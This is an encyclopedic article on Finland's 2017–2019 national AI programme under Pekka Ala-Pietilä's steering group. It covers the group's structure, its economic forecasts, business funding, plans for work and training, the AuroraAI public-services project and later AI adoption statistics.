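# Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme, 2017–2019, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä's steering group

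## How the programme was set up and who ran it

Finland's Artificial Intelligence Programme, also called AI Finland, was an effort by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment to spread the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in companies, public services and working life. It ran from May 2017 to spring 2019. Mika Lintilä, the Minister of Economic Affairs, started it, and a ten-person steering group directed it under Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. AI here mostly meant machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data and use them, for example, to predict when a machine will need repair. The programme aimed to make Finland a leader in applying AI, regardless of who had invented it.

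### Why Finland wanted a programme

Finland has about 5.5 million people, and for years its technology industry was identified with Nokia. When Nokia changed chief executives in 2006, its market share was around 35%, according to Finland Abroad's *Changing the guard at Nokia*. In 2014 it sold its phone business to Microsoft. Computer Weekly's *Finnish government backs national AI development strategy* described the new interest in AI as a search for the next Nokia, a company that would bring the country international recognition again.

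The steering group's own argument had more to do with productivity. Its first report, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), attributed up to two-thirds of economic growth to the ability to use new technology. It listed expertise, good data and a habit of cooperation among Finland's strengths, and limited resources and a small home market among its weaknesses. These strengths and weaknesses favour using AI over building it. One member of the public made the point more bluntly in the group's online survey, saying that Finland could not compete with American and Chinese giants in creating AI platforms, except perhaps in a few niches, and should concentrate on using them inventively.

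Prime Minister Juha Sipilä's government had already made digitalisation one of its key projects when he held a seminar on AI in Helsinki on 7 February 2017. He proposed a vision of Finland as the world leader in AI, according to Aalto University's *Finland wants to be world's number one in artificial intelligence* (2017). The panel included Lintilä; Samuel Kaski, a professor of computer science at Aalto University; Olli-Pekka Heinonen, head of the national education agency; and Antti Rinne, chair of the opposition Social Democrats, who would succeed Sipilä as prime minister. Kaski and Heinonen later took part in the programme. Kaski said after the seminar that the participants wanted a commitment to AI that went beyond one government's agenda.

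### The appointment of 18 May 2017

Three months later, on 18 May, Lintilä announced a goal that was narrower in subject, though hardly in ambition: Finland should become a leading country in the application of AI. The same day he appointed the steering group to prepare a programme. The group boiled its assignment down to four questions:

1. How can the public and private sectors best make sure that companies get enough support to produce innovations based on AI?
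2. How can data-driven businesses benefit from reusing information that public bodies hold?
3. How will AI affect individuals, the future of work and society more widely?
4. What does the public sector have to do as the country moves into an age of AI?

According to the ministry's 2017 report, Lintilä's appointment decision gave the group five tasks. The group was to describe the state and prospects of AI and robotics in Finland and abroad, propose a target for the country, and propose measures to reach it, with special attention to innovation, working life and training. It was also to draw up a model for carrying out the plan and suggest how its own remit and membership might grow to deal with longer-term changes in society.

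All five tasks were to describe, propose or draw up something. The summary mentions no budget and no power to direct a ministry, an agency or a company. The steering group was an advisory body, so others had to fund its recommendations or put them into law. Business Finland, the state agency that funds company innovation, had the grant money. The Ministry of Finance was in charge of AuroraAI, a project to link public and private services around events in a person's life. When the group concluded that the Public Procurement Act hindered joint development between companies and public bodies, it could only recommend a review of the act.

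The group's mandate was also short, lasting two years at most because it ended with Sipilä's government, despite the wish at the February seminar for something longer. Ala-Pietilä and his deputy, Ilona Lundström, wrote in October 2017 that they hoped the work would extend over several years. A later programme, AI 4.0, took up part of the work. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Artificial Intelligence 4.0* (2022) records that Lintilä appointed a new steering group under Jussi Herlin in November 2020.

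### The chair

Ala-Pietilä was born in 1957 and joined Nokia in 1984. He ran Nokia Mobile Phones, the handset business, from 1992 to 1998 and was president of the whole company from 1999 to 2005, according to Huhtamaki's *Pekka Ala-Pietilä*. He was never Nokia's chief executive, although some press reports, including one in Computer Weekly, call him its former "president and CEO". When Nokia (2005) announced his resignation, it named him as President and Jorma Ollila as Chairman and Chief Executive, a post Ollila had held for more than 13 years.

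After Nokia he co-founded Blyk, an advertising-funded mobile phone service, and led it from 2006 to 2011. He joined the board of Huhtamäki, a packaging company, in 2012 and chaired it from 2013 to 2024, a period that covers the whole AI programme. SAP's *Dr. h.c. Pekka Ala-Pietilae* records that in those years he also chaired the media company Sanoma, sat on the supervisory board of SAP, the German business software company, and from June 2018 chaired the European Commission's expert group on AI.

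SAP's shareholders elected him to the company's supervisory board in May 2024, and he has chaired it since. In a March 2026 letter, *Message from Pekka Ala-Pietilä, Chairman, SAP Supervisory Board*, he asked them for one more year so that René Obermann could take over in 2027. According to HERE Technologies' *Mr. Pekka Ala-Pietilä*, he also chairs the supervisory board of HERE, a digital mapping company, and gave up the Sanoma chair in 2026.

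Ala-Pietilä's newest Finnish post reunites him with Lundström and Lintilä, whom he worked with in 2017. Since January 2026 he has chaired the board of Sitra, a public innovation fund that reports to parliament. Lundström joined the board at the same time, and Lintilä chaired the supervisory board that appointed them both (Sitra, 2025). Lintilä still held that position in April 2026, when he signed the fund's annual report to parliament (Sitra, 2026).

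### The steering group

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (2019), the programme's final report, lists ten members.

| Member | Employer or role | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Pekka Ala-Pietilä (chair) | Huhtamäki | Packaging |
| Ilona Lundström (deputy chair) | Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment | Government |
| Merja Fischer | Finnish Leadership Academy | Leadership training |
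| Samuel Kaski | Aalto University | Research |
| Ilkka Kivimäki | Equity investor | Investment |
| Taina Kulmala | Prime Minister's Office | Government |
| Jyrki Nurmi | Valmet Automotive | Car manufacturing |
| Jukka Ryhänen | Combient | Network of large Nordic companies |
| Antti Vasara | VTT Technical Research Centre of Finland | State-owned research |
| Sonja Ängeslevä | Zynga | Games |

Six of the ten members came from business, if the investor and the leadership trainer count as business, and two each came from central government and research. This mix suits the programme's purpose as stated in the appointment decision, which was to make AI and robotics cornerstones of the success of Finnish companies. It suits the rest of the assignment less well, because the group also had to propose changes to work, training and public services but had no member from a trade union, a hospital, a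 municipality, the Ministry of Finance or the Ministry of Education and Culture. Most of these interests were represented in the sub-groups.

### Secretariat and sub-groups

A small secretariat did the day-to-day work. The organisation chart in the final report shows six people: Olli Koski, Jussi Nissilä and Maikki Sipinen from the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, Aleksi Kopponen from the Ministry of Finance, Mika Klemettinen from Business Finland and Kalle Kantola from VTT. The report's appendix adds a seventh, Lasse Laitinen, also from the economic affairs ministry.

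Three sub-groups started work in 2017. Mika Vehviläinen of Cargotec, which makes cargo-handling equipment, chaired the group on expertise and innovations. Its members came largely from big industrial firms such as Nokia, Kone, ABB and Siemens, along with the education ministry and the Helsinki hospital district. Kimmo Alkio of the IT services company Tieto led the group on data and the platform economy, meaning business built on digital marketplaces and shared data. Osmo Soininvaara of Aalto University, a former leader of the Greens, led the group on the transformation of society and work. His group was the one that included organised labour, with three union confederations sitting alongside employers' organisations, economists and a member of parliament.

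The ethics group started later, in spring 2018, and was chaired by Meeri Haataja of Saidot, a young AI governance company. It was the smallest group, with nine members besides its chair. Several came from companies, including the retailer Kesko and the healthcare provider Terveystalo. Others came from the University of Helsinki, the city of Porvoo and a local AI society in Turku.

The programme used an existing group, DigiNYT, for its work on public services. Under Heinonen, DigiNYT monitored the government's digitalisation goals and the development of IT in public administration, and contributed to the public-sector part of the reports. Its members included senior officials from several ministries, the social insurance institution Kela and the municipalities. DigiNYT gave the Ministry of Finance a means of taking part in the programme that the steering group did not provide.

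Overlapping membership connected the groups. Seven of the ten steering group members also sat on at least one of these groups; Kaski, for example, was on both Vehviläinen's and Alkio's. Each of the four sub-groups had a secretariat member to keep its work moving, and Kopponen did the same for DigiNYT while coordinating AuroraAI.

### The network of networks

The steering group called its way of working a "network of networks". It aimed to bring many interests into the preparation quickly, through people its members and chairs could reach, instead of leaving the job to a closed committee.

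In 2017 the steering group met five times before its first report, and the secretariat and chairs met in between. The sub-groups developed proposals in their own fields. An open workshop brought in another 72 experts, and the public could answer seven questions on a government consultation website until 22 September. The secretariat also collected information on what companies, universities and ministries were already doing with AI. Ala-Pietilä and Lundström later wrote that this overview had helped them connect those involved and find gaps in the national effort. More people joined after the first report. Counting chairs and secretaries, Vehviläinen's group grew from 10 names in 2017 to 23 in 2019, and Alkio's from 15 to 29, while Soininvaara's stayed at 22. Ala-Pietilä and Lundström put the number of experts in the sub-groups at more than 100.

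This way of working was cheap and fast, since the participants were largely volunteers. Kantola told Computer Weekly that the aim was to get things moving, not to write "some long, boring report". But a network built from its members' contacts tends to consist of people who are already close to the subject. The public consultation drew 46 answers, which the group said clearly came from people with expertise. None of the published membership lists includes a consumer organisation or the data protection ombudsman, although the use of personal data came up in much of the work.

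A network also could not make anyone act. Companies joined if they saw a benefit, and ministries kept control of their own budgets and bills. The steering group could not follow up its own recommendations because its mandate was about to expire, so it proposed that a new monitoring group or a broader forum for cooperation do so.

### The reports and the claim to be first

Ala-Pietilä's group presented its first report, with eight recommended "key actions", on 23 October 2017 at Finlandia Hall in Helsinki, at an event that also launched a national roadmap for the platform economy. The English version is dated 18 December, which explains why some accounts place the strategy at the end of the year. Soininvaara's group published its report on work, *Tekoälyajan työ* (Koski and Husso 2018), on 20 June 2018, ahead of the August date the steering group had announced. The English translation came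 out in September. By the end of the programme, the list of key actions had grown to eleven, with additions on work, ethics and security.

The English final report is dated 12 June 2019, six days after Rinne's government took office. Most of it must have been written earlier, since it places the May 2017 launch "nearly two years ago" and gives 11 March 2019 as the cut-off for one of the appendices. It addresses the next stage to "the next Government", so the people who had commissioned the advice would no longer decide what to do with it.

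In the final report, Ala-Pietilä and Lundström described Finland as "one of the first countries in Europe" to launch a national AI programme. The state's promotional material, Finland Toolbox's *Artificial Intelligence from Finland*, uses similar wording for the world as a whole. Accounts of the programme sometimes call Finland the first country in Europe with a national AI strategy, but it has a fair claim to that only on a narrow definition, such as a full strategy from an EU government that stayed in office to begin carrying it out. France had published a national AI plan in March 2017, two months before Lintilä's announcement, although the government behind it left office that May. In Britain, an independent review for the government appeared about a week before the Finnish report, with recommendations for building up the AI industry.

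The final report lists "actions taken" under each of the eleven key actions. It states that these lists combine actions the programme initiated with others already under way independently of it, to give an overall picture of AI in Finland. This makes the lists useful as a survey of the field but a poor measure of the programme's results. The steering group may have been responsible for a listed research centre, course or funding scheme, or may have had no part in it, and finding out requires checking the history of each one.

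## Leading in the use of AI: the economic case and what companies received

### Applying AI instead of inventing it

Lintilä set the goal of leading in the application of AI but left the steering group to work out what that meant. In the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's 2017 report, the group said that other countries would produce most new AI and that Finland should become good at using it. For a Finnish crane maker, this could mean taking machine-learning software from an American company and training it on data from its own cranes, so it could repair the cranes before they broke down. The group cited an estimate that about 350 companies in Finland already specialised in applying AI, and that three-quarters of them used an outside platform such as Microsoft's, IBM's or Google's.

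The group based its case mainly on the kind of companies Finland has. Finnish makers of forestry, mining and cargo-handling machines are world leaders in their niches, and they had collected large amounts of data through the maintenance and other services they sell with the machines. They also sell to other businesses, a market where consumer platforms such as Google and Facebook had less of a head start. By 2019 the group had developed this into a case for "small data", AI methods that learn from few examples, because a factory rarely has the millions of similar records that a social network has. Finland's health records and its well-educated, technology-friendly population were also advantages.

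Finland had a small home market, few companies with global reach, and no strong layer of mid-sized firms like Germany's *Mittelstand*. Another weakness was that it had scattered its resources over small, separate projects.

One difficulty with this strategy is that a competitor in Germany or South Korea can rent the same software. Finnish companies therefore need something the competitor lacks, such as better data or engineers who understand both the machine and the model. The steering group partly conceded the point, writing that applying AI was not enough and that Finland also had to produce world-class research.

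It proposed eight key actions:

1. Make companies more competitive with AI, through company-led "ecosystems" and small grants for first trials.
2. Use data in every sector, partly by letting people decide who may use data about them (the MyData principle).
3. Make AI quicker and easier to adopt, with an accelerator and areas for testing.
4. Secure top expertise, by setting up a research centre, widening AI training and recruiting abroad.
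5. Make bold investments, including a permanent EUR 100 million increase in innovation funding from 2019.
6. Build the world's best public services, starting with a digital assistant called Aurora.
7. Find new ways for public bodies and companies to work together.
8. Make Finland a trendsetter, above all by influencing the EU's plans for AI.

An ecosystem in this sense is a group of companies, researchers and public bodies that develop products together and share data and skills.

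### Two paths to 2030

The steering group supported its plan with forecasts from two consulting firms. McKinsey, which had studied automation and AI in nine European countries it considered digital front-runners, described two paths for Finland. On the passive path, Finland falls behind other countries in AI and concentrates on making existing activities more efficient. GDP grows by 0.8% a year until 2030, and net employment falls by 0.5%. On the active path, companies and public bodies adopt AI energetically and use it to create growth in new areas. GDP per person grows by 3% a year, and net employment rises by up to 5%.

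Small differences in annual growth add up. Over the 13 years from 2017 to 2030, growth of 0.8% a year compounds to an increase of about 11% (1.008^13 ≈ 1.11), while 3% a year compounds to about 47% (1.03^13 ≈ 1.47).

These two numbers are not directly comparable because the first is for total GDP and the second is for GDP per person. If the population grew by 0.3% a year, GDP growth of 0.8% would mean only about 0.5% per person, or 7% over the 13 years, and the per-person comparison would be 7% against 47%. If the population shrank, the gap would be narrower than it first appears.

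A bigger problem is that the paths differ both in how fast Finland adopts AI and in whether it uses AI for new business or for cutting costs, so the figures don't show how much Finland would gain from faster adoption alone. Outsiders also could not check the calculation, because the Finnish numbers come from an appendix that McKinsey did not publish. The equivalent appendix for Estonia, McKinsey & Company's *Shaping the future of work in Europe’s 9 digital front-runner countries* (2017), is public. It draws on McKinsey's framework for estimating how much work machines could automate and on a survey of firms, but its results are for a different economy.

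### What was supposed to double

The second forecast came from Accenture, working with the economics consultancy Frontier Economics. According to the steering group, the two firms ranked Finland second, after the United States, among 11 developed countries for AI's potential effect on growth. The group also wrote that "the growth of economic value in the Finnish economy" could double by 2030.

The original, Purdy and Daugherty's *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, differs on the number of countries and the date. It modelled 12 countries and used 2035 as the year of comparison. The doubling refers to the annual growth rate, which for Finland rises from 2.1% to 4.1%. Accenture's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016), lists Finland as one of five countries whose growth rates could double.

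A reader could easily take the Finnish sentence to mean that the economy itself would double, which would need growth of about 5.5% a year from 2017 to 2030. Accenture forecast a much smaller increase. In the country figures that accompanied its study, *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth*, Finnish output in 2035 is USD 288 billion without AI and USD 392 billion with it, a gain of about 36%.

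Even this gain depends mostly on one modelling choice. Economists usually treat a new technology as something that makes existing labour and capital more productive. Purdy and Daugherty also treated AI as a new factor of production, a hybrid of labour and capital that adds to the workforce and improves as it learns. In their model, AI adds USD 104 billion to Finnish output, but only USD 11 billion of that comes from making existing labour and capital more productive. Without the new factor, AI would raise output in 2035 by about 4%.

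The model also assumes that countries achieve half of AI's technical potential and that employment stays constant in the long run, so it cannot support any claim about jobs. It then adjusts the gains for each country's "absorptive capacity", an index of factors such as digital infrastructure, regulation and investment. Finland's high ranking therefore partly reflects a judgement, built into the model, that Finland is good at taking up technology. That judgement is reasonable, but the ranking is not independent evidence for it. Frontier Economics' *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence* made the productivity gains conditional on adoption taking firm hold, which the Finnish programme still had to bring about.

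### Ecosystems for the front-runners

The programme mainly offered companies a chance to learn from one another. It brought together 15 ecosystems, with people from more than 100 organisations, in fields including healthcare, energy, manufacturing and logistics. One ecosystem, One Sea, worked on autonomous shipping, and others on smart buildings and intelligent packaging. The programme gave them expert advice, contacts and help with applying for funding. Members compared their experiences of training models, using data and making systems reliable, and found that their problems were largely the same across industries.

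The organisers sought out companies that had already made progress with AI. In the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's final report, the steering group divided Finnish businesses into a few front-runners and many companies just starting to use AI. The ecosystems mostly served the front-runners. The rest got blog articles with examples, a free online tool for checking their readiness to use AI, and regional outreach with the Federation of Finnish Enterprises.

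Joint work with public hospitals was harder. Public healthcare providers measure performance by work with patients, so a doctor who spends time developing an AI tool looks less productive. Under procurement law, a hospital may also have to put the finished tool out to tender and risks paying again for a product it helped to create. The first obstacle was neither technical nor legal, so a review of the Public Procurement Act would not have removed it.

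### The accelerator and the trouble with trials

Finnish organisations were running many small AI trials but struggled to turn them into systems that people use every day. Finland's Artificial Intelligence Accelerator opened in August 2018 under Technology Industries of Finland, an industry association, to address this problem. It put small groups of companies through a six-month course with suppliers, startups and researchers, working in three-week rounds. Each company had its own project, and the others provided advice and some peer pressure.

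The first group started in October 2018 and worked on speech technology for Finnish. It included the telecoms operator Elisa, the media company Alma Media, the retailer S Group and four technology suppliers. One company wanted to keep its voice-operated customer service open outside office hours, another wanted to let customers buy services by speaking, and a third wanted speech tools for its staff. The companies were due to present their applications in May 2019, but the final report gives no results.

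Two more groups began in March 2019. One set out to build a recommendation system that would show users why it suggested something and let them move their preferences between services. The other worked on software to check purchase contracts against an organisation's own terms and to draft changes.

A survey by the accelerator helps to explain why trials stalled. Companies could get the technology easily enough, but they lacked specialists and a clear idea of where AI would make them money. Many also needed to sort out their data and basic digital systems before they could use AI daily, although a small trial could run without this work. The steering group acknowledged that the accelerator, which had three user companies in its first six-month group, could not meet the needs of the whole business sector.

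### Public money: AI Business and FCAI

Business Finland's AI Business programme was a much larger source of support. It started at the beginning of 2018 and covered AI and the platform economy. In its first year it provided EUR 34 million for 115 projects, an average of about EUR 300,000 each, which made it the agency's biggest programme. It could allocate EUR 100 million over four years.

Business Finland could also lend EUR 60 million over the first two years to "Growth Engines", companies building platforms for whole industries. It had chosen five by the final report, and each aimed to generate more than EUR 1 billion in business, exports or investment in Finland.

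In 2017 the steering group had asked for a permanent increase of EUR 100 million in innovation funding, mainly for applying AI and for company-led ecosystems. AI Business grants averaged far less, at EUR 25 million a year, although the two amounts do not cover exactly the same things. Strong demand for the grants shows that companies were interested in AI, but not how many of the 115 projects led to a product or a working system.

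In early 2019 the private American investment firm TCV put EUR 175 million into RELEX Solutions, a Helsinki company whose software helps shops manage their supply chains and reduce waste. That was five times what AI Business had paid out in 2018. Business Finland had supported RELEX since its startup phase, well before the AI programme, so the investment is better evidence for the value of long-term innovation funding than for the steering group's work.

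In research, the main addition was the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), which Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and VTT launched at the beginning of 2019. The Academy of Finland, the state's research funding agency, gave it a "flagship" grant of EUR 8.3 million for 2019–2022. In the same round, a cancer research centre that uses AI techniques received EUR 11 million. FCAI's planners expected most of its money to come from the host institutions and other partners, bringing total funding to EUR 250 million over eight years.

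The steering group called the flagship grant "far from sufficient in international competition". Two of its members, Kaski of Aalto and Vasara of VTT, had an interest in the grant, but the sums support the group's assessment. FCAI also fitted the strategy well because its researchers were strong in the small-data methods that industrial firms needed.

### Vake and the policies that followed

The largest promise came from Vake, a state-owned development company due to start operating in 2019 with AI as its first theme. It was prepared to invest up to EUR 100 million a year in AI, four times the average annual grants from AI Business, if it found suitable projects. But the plan depended on the next government, which had other priorities. In 2020 Sanna Marin's government turned Vake into a climate fund, and the AI plan lapsed before it had much effect.

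The ministry returned to AI with Herlin's AI 4.0 programme, which ran until 2022 and had a narrower audience of manufacturing companies, especially small and medium-sized ones. It also linked digital technology to cutting emissions. Focusing on smaller manufacturers made sense because the earlier programme's ecosystems had mostly served companies that were already well ahead.

Since then, computing power and research funding have become more prominent in national policy. In December 2024 the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, chose Kajaani in Finland as one of its first seven sites for an "AI factory", which combines a supercomputer with support for companies and researchers. A Finnish law for 2024–2030 raises state funding for research and development. The national goal is for public and private R&D spending together to reach 4% of GDP by 2030, the same percentage the steering group asked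 for in 2017. Finland still intends to apply AI widely, but it now also puts considerable money into the capacity to develop it.

### Company adoption since 2023

The steering group never specified what share of companies would have to use AI for Finland to count as a leader. The closest available test is the share of enterprises with at least ten employees that use AI, which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes.

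The 2023 figures for Denmark and Finland come from TechRound, the 2024 figures from EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*, and the 2025 figures from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The 2025 figures were still the latest in Eurostat's 2026 edition, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Sweden's 2023 figure and Finland's 2024 figure are calculated from reported changes.

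| Share of enterprises using AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15.2% | 27.6% | 42.0% |
| Finland | 15.1% | about 24% | 37.8% |
| Sweden | about 10.4% | 25.1% | 35.0% |
| EU | 8.0% | 13.5% | 20.0% |

Finland had the second-highest share of enterprises using AI in the EU in both 2023 and 2025, at nearly twice the average rate. By this measure, it is a leading country in the application of AI. Large companies account for much of this strength. According to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 38 per cent used Artificial Intelligence technologies in 2025* (2025), the rate is 68% among enterprises with at least 100 employees and 80% in information and communication. The divide between front-runners and the rest that the steering group described in 2019 therefore remains.

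The result is much harder to credit to the programme. The programme ended in 2019, and most of the rise came after 2023, when generative AI tools such as ChatGPT were spreading worldwide. Between 2023 and 2025 the Finnish rate rose by about 23 percentage points, compared with 27 in Denmark and 25 in Sweden. Finnish companies did not pull ahead of their Nordic neighbours, as they might have done if AI Finland had given them a lasting advantage. The programme may still have helped Finland keep up, but all three countries already had well-digitalised economies, and nobody can observe how Finland would have done without it.

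The survey also counts any use of AI, so a company that writes marketing copy with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs its factory with machine learning. Statistics Sweden's *ICT usage in enterprises, 2025* (2025) reports that a significant share of enterprises lack a clearly defined purpose. Adoption can therefore be high even if the problem that the accelerator tried to solve remains.

### Growth since 2017

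Economic growth has been far weaker than the steering group hoped. Finland's GDP grew by well under 1% a year on average from 2017 to 2024, and shrank in 2020 and 2023. On McKinsey's active path, GDP per person would have risen by about 23% in those seven years. The economy stayed much closer to the passive path, even though Finnish companies were among the quickest in Europe to adopt AI.

These growth figures do not show whether the strategy worked. The pandemic, the loss of trade with Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and higher interest rates all held back growth, and most companies that now use AI started using it too recently to have much effect on the figures. The EUR 34 million that AI Business provided in 2018 was about 0.015% of Finland's GDP, too little to show up in national growth even if every project had gone well.

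## Plans for work, education and public services

### The forecast for jobs

Soininvaara's sub-group studied how companies' adoption of AI would affect employees' jobs. Koski and Husso edited its June 2018 report, known in English as *Work in the age of artificial intelligence*. Members took part as individual experts and a recommendation needed only a majority, so the report did not commit the unions or employers' organisations they came from.

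The group expected AI to affect employment less in Finland than in countries such as Germany because of the kind of work Finns do. In 2015 about 9% of Finnish jobs were "Taylorised", against about 30% in Germany. The term comes from Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who split factory work into small, repeated steps. Such steps are the easiest to automate. The English version of the programme's final report calls Taylorised jobs "tailored jobs", which suggests nearly the opposite. The percentages came from an unpublished working paper, so readers could not easily check them.

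Koski and Husso also listed estimates that varied much more. A 2014 study of whole occupations found that computers threatened a third of Finnish employment. A 2016 paper for the OECD, which assessed the separate tasks within each job, put the share at less than 7%. A 2018 OECD study found that about a third of Finnish jobs were at medium or high risk, meaning at least a 50% chance of automation, which was the third-lowest share among 32 countries. McKinsey expected AI to remove about 15% of Finnish jobs by 2030, before counting any new ones. The international comparisons mostly support the view that Finland was less exposed than other countries, but they don't establish how many jobs it would lose.

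The 9% figure is also the wrong measure because it counts routine jobs. The group's own chapter on employment explained that machines which learn from data can also do non-routine work, such as translation and medical diagnosis. Soininvaara wrote in his introduction that AI would take work from lawyers, doctors and bank managers too. A country with few assembly-line jobs and many office jobs may therefore lose fewer jobs to industrial robots than other countries do, but more to AI. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment nevertheless repeated the figure in its final report and concluded that AI would probably replace relatively few jobs, though some sectors could lose theirs quickly, as shops might once automatic checkouts became reliable.

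Finnish unemployment rose from under 7% in 2019 to around 10% in late 2025, but the economy was weak for other reasons, so AI's effect can't be isolated from the national rate. The generative tools that spread after 2023 write text and computer code, which is mostly the non-routine office work that the 9% figure leaves out. The group may still be right that job losses will be small, but its main argument for this is now much weaker.

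The steering group was more worried about skills. Finland already had too few highly educated specialists, while people with little education struggled to find work, and the group expected AI to widen this mismatch. McKinsey forecast that the share of highly educated workers would have to rise from 44% in 2016 to about 51% in 2030, but Finns' education level had stopped rising in the 1990s. AI can also make a job easier to enter. Satellite navigation lets a newcomer drive a taxi without knowing the streets, which removes the experienced driver's advantage.

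The group advised that innovation funding should support new kinds of production and new ways of organising work, rather than try to speed up automation. It drew on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation removes tasks but also lowers prices and creates new tasks, both of which raise demand for labour. Companies in the model automate more than is good for society because they ignore the losses of the workers they replace. The steering group accepted the advice in its final report, although its other key actions encouraged companies to adopt AI of almost any kind as quickly as possible.

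### Who should pay for learning

According to Koski and Husso, about a million people of working age might need to update their skills. The group's main remedy was a learning account or voucher, which every adult of working age could spend on courses from different providers. The state, employers and employees would share the cost. The self-employed, the unemployed and people outside the labour force would have the same right to training. The Employment Fund, a new body formed from the unemployment insurance and education funds, could run the system.

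The ministry's final report also proposed a right to an average of one week of paid study a year, with the employer covering the salary, which is about 2% of annual pay. Opinions differed on whether the employer or the state should pay for the teaching.

The dispute was also about who would choose the courses. An employer usually knows which skills it will need, but has little reason to pay for skills that help an employee find a job elsewhere. A voucher gives the choice to the employee, who may know less about which skills will be in demand. The group hoped that small certificates, which it compared to driving licences, would make such training more useful. Other employers could see what someone had learned, and job-matching software could use the certificates to suggest better jobs, even to people already in work. When those people moved, their old jobs would be open to people with fewer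 skills.

Little money was available for these plans at the time. The 2018 supplementary budget provided EUR 10 million, or EUR 10 for each of the million people, for short courses leading to part of a qualification or a smaller set of skills.

Marin's government did not introduce a universal account. In 2021 it opened the Service Centre for Continuous Learning and Employment, a public body that decides which training to fund for working-age people. Two of the group's other ideas became law. Finland extended compulsory education to the age of 18 in 2021, and since 2022 employers have had to pay compensation for clauses that stop employees from moving to a competitor. Both ideas had supporters well outside the AI programme, so the group's influence is hard to judge. Policy on paid study moved away from the group's ideas in 2024, when Petteri Orpo's government abolished the adult education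 allowance, a benefit for employees and self-employed people who took time off to study.

### Elements of AI

The best-known course connected with the programme is Elements of AI, a free online introduction for people who cannot program. The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a Finnish technology company, opened it in spring 2018. It uses short texts and exercises to explain ideas such as probability, machine learning and neural networks. Its creators first hoped to reach 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. According to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, more than 100,000 people took the course within a few months.

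The steering group listed the course among its "actions taken", but the ministry became more involved in it only after the programme had ended. In December 2019, at the end of its EU presidency, Finland offered to translate the course into all the EU's official languages at the ministry's expense. The new goal was to reach 1% of EU citizens, about 4.5 million people. By 2023 around a million people had signed up worldwide, a large audience for a university course but less than a quarter of that goal.

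Sign-ups are also a poor measure of learning. Most people who start a free online course never finish it, and those who finish this one have learned what AI is, which is not enough to use it at work. In June 2018 the university offered a next step by opening its first-year computer science studies to everyone free of charge, with a EUR 1.5 million grant for a pilot until 2020.

The final report gives a clearer result for Integrify, a company that trains immigrants as programmers on a much smaller scale. Integrify taught more than 60 people in 2018, and 80% of those who completed its six-month course were working as junior programmers. Elements of AI could give many people a basic understanding of AI cheaply, but retraining someone for a new occupation takes months of intensive teaching.

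### AuroraAI and the student who moves

The programme's main project in public services was AuroraAI. A student who gets a university place in another city may need a flat, a student benefit, a new health centre and a bus pass, each from a different organisation that knows nothing about the others. The Ministry of Finance wanted to organise services around the move. In spring 2018, it started pilots on three such "life events": moving to a place of study, getting into work by developing skills, and the wellbeing of children and parents when family relationships change.

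In the system that followed, the student could describe her situation to a chatbot or in a profile. A recommendation engine would then suggest services from a national catalogue that matched her answers. A common interface would let the organisations' systems communicate, and an AuroraAI account would manage her profile across the network.

The state also expected to gain. Managers would be able to use combined data to see what different groups needed and direct services to them earlier. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment hoped this would also reduce the misuse and overuse of services.

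### Why the student's data could not follow her

The student would not have to give every office the same information if her data moved with her, as it would under the MyData principle. Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to help, because it gives people the right to obtain their data and have one organisation send it directly to another.

The right applies only if the organisation processes the data on the basis of consent or a contract. The regulation recognises four other grounds: a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, the exercise of official authority, and legitimate interests. A phone company holds the student's data under a contract, so she can have it transferred. Kela, the social insurance institution, pays her benefit because the law requires it to, so she has no right to have that data transferred.

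She can't solve the problem by agreeing to the transfer. According to the ministry, a public body cannot offer portability on the basis of consent if the new use is unrelated to its legal duties. The GDPR also treats consent given to public authorities with caution, because people who depend on an authority may not feel free to refuse.

A special act had already removed this obstacle for one register, Koski, a national database of study records. It allows people to consent to the release of their data to an authority or anyone else, and to withdraw that consent later. The student could therefore share her study record, but the act does not cover her benefits or health records. Judging by Koski, the obstacle lay largely in Finnish law, which parliament could change one register at a time.

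The steering group wanted a quicker option, a MyData "sandbox" in which volunteers would let new services use data that public bodies held about them. In this restricted test environment, officials would find out whether the services were useful enough to justify changing the law, and prepare amendments that covered several ministries at once. But even a trial with volunteers needs a legal basis for moving their data, so some of the legislation that the trial was meant to inform would have to be passed first.

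### How AuroraAI ended

After a preparatory phase, AuroraAI ran as a full programme from 31 January 2020 to 31 December 2022. The Ministry of Finance's closing report, *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti* (Ruostetsaari 2023), put spending at EUR 9.7 million out of a budget of EUR 11.2 million. About 85% of the budget was for technology. The programme underspent partly because grants for connecting other organisations' services to the network came to less than planned. A further EUR 750,000 went to maintenance and small improvements in 2023.

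The programme produced software, including the recommendation engine, the common interface, the account and the chatbot technology, and published the source code. Demand was modest at first. In early 2023 DigiFinland, the state-owned company selling the chatbot and other user interfaces, had orders for them from two customers, the National Police Board and the prison and probation service. DigiFinland could not sell to municipalities, which run many of the services a newly arrived student needs, so municipalities had to adapt the free code themselves.

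Two consulting firms, Owal Group and 4Front, evaluated the programme for the ministry. According to Ruostetsaari's summary of their findings, it had delivered the required outputs and broadly met its goals, although the goals were so general that this was hard to judge. The pilots mostly went well, but the programme had little time or money to make the improvements that the pilots showed were needed. It had started slowly, and few people outside its core group knew about its results. The evaluators also noted that it had left out strong electronic identification, the kind of login Finns use for banking and tax. This limited what authorities could do with the system, because they couldn't safely show a student her own records without confirming her identity.

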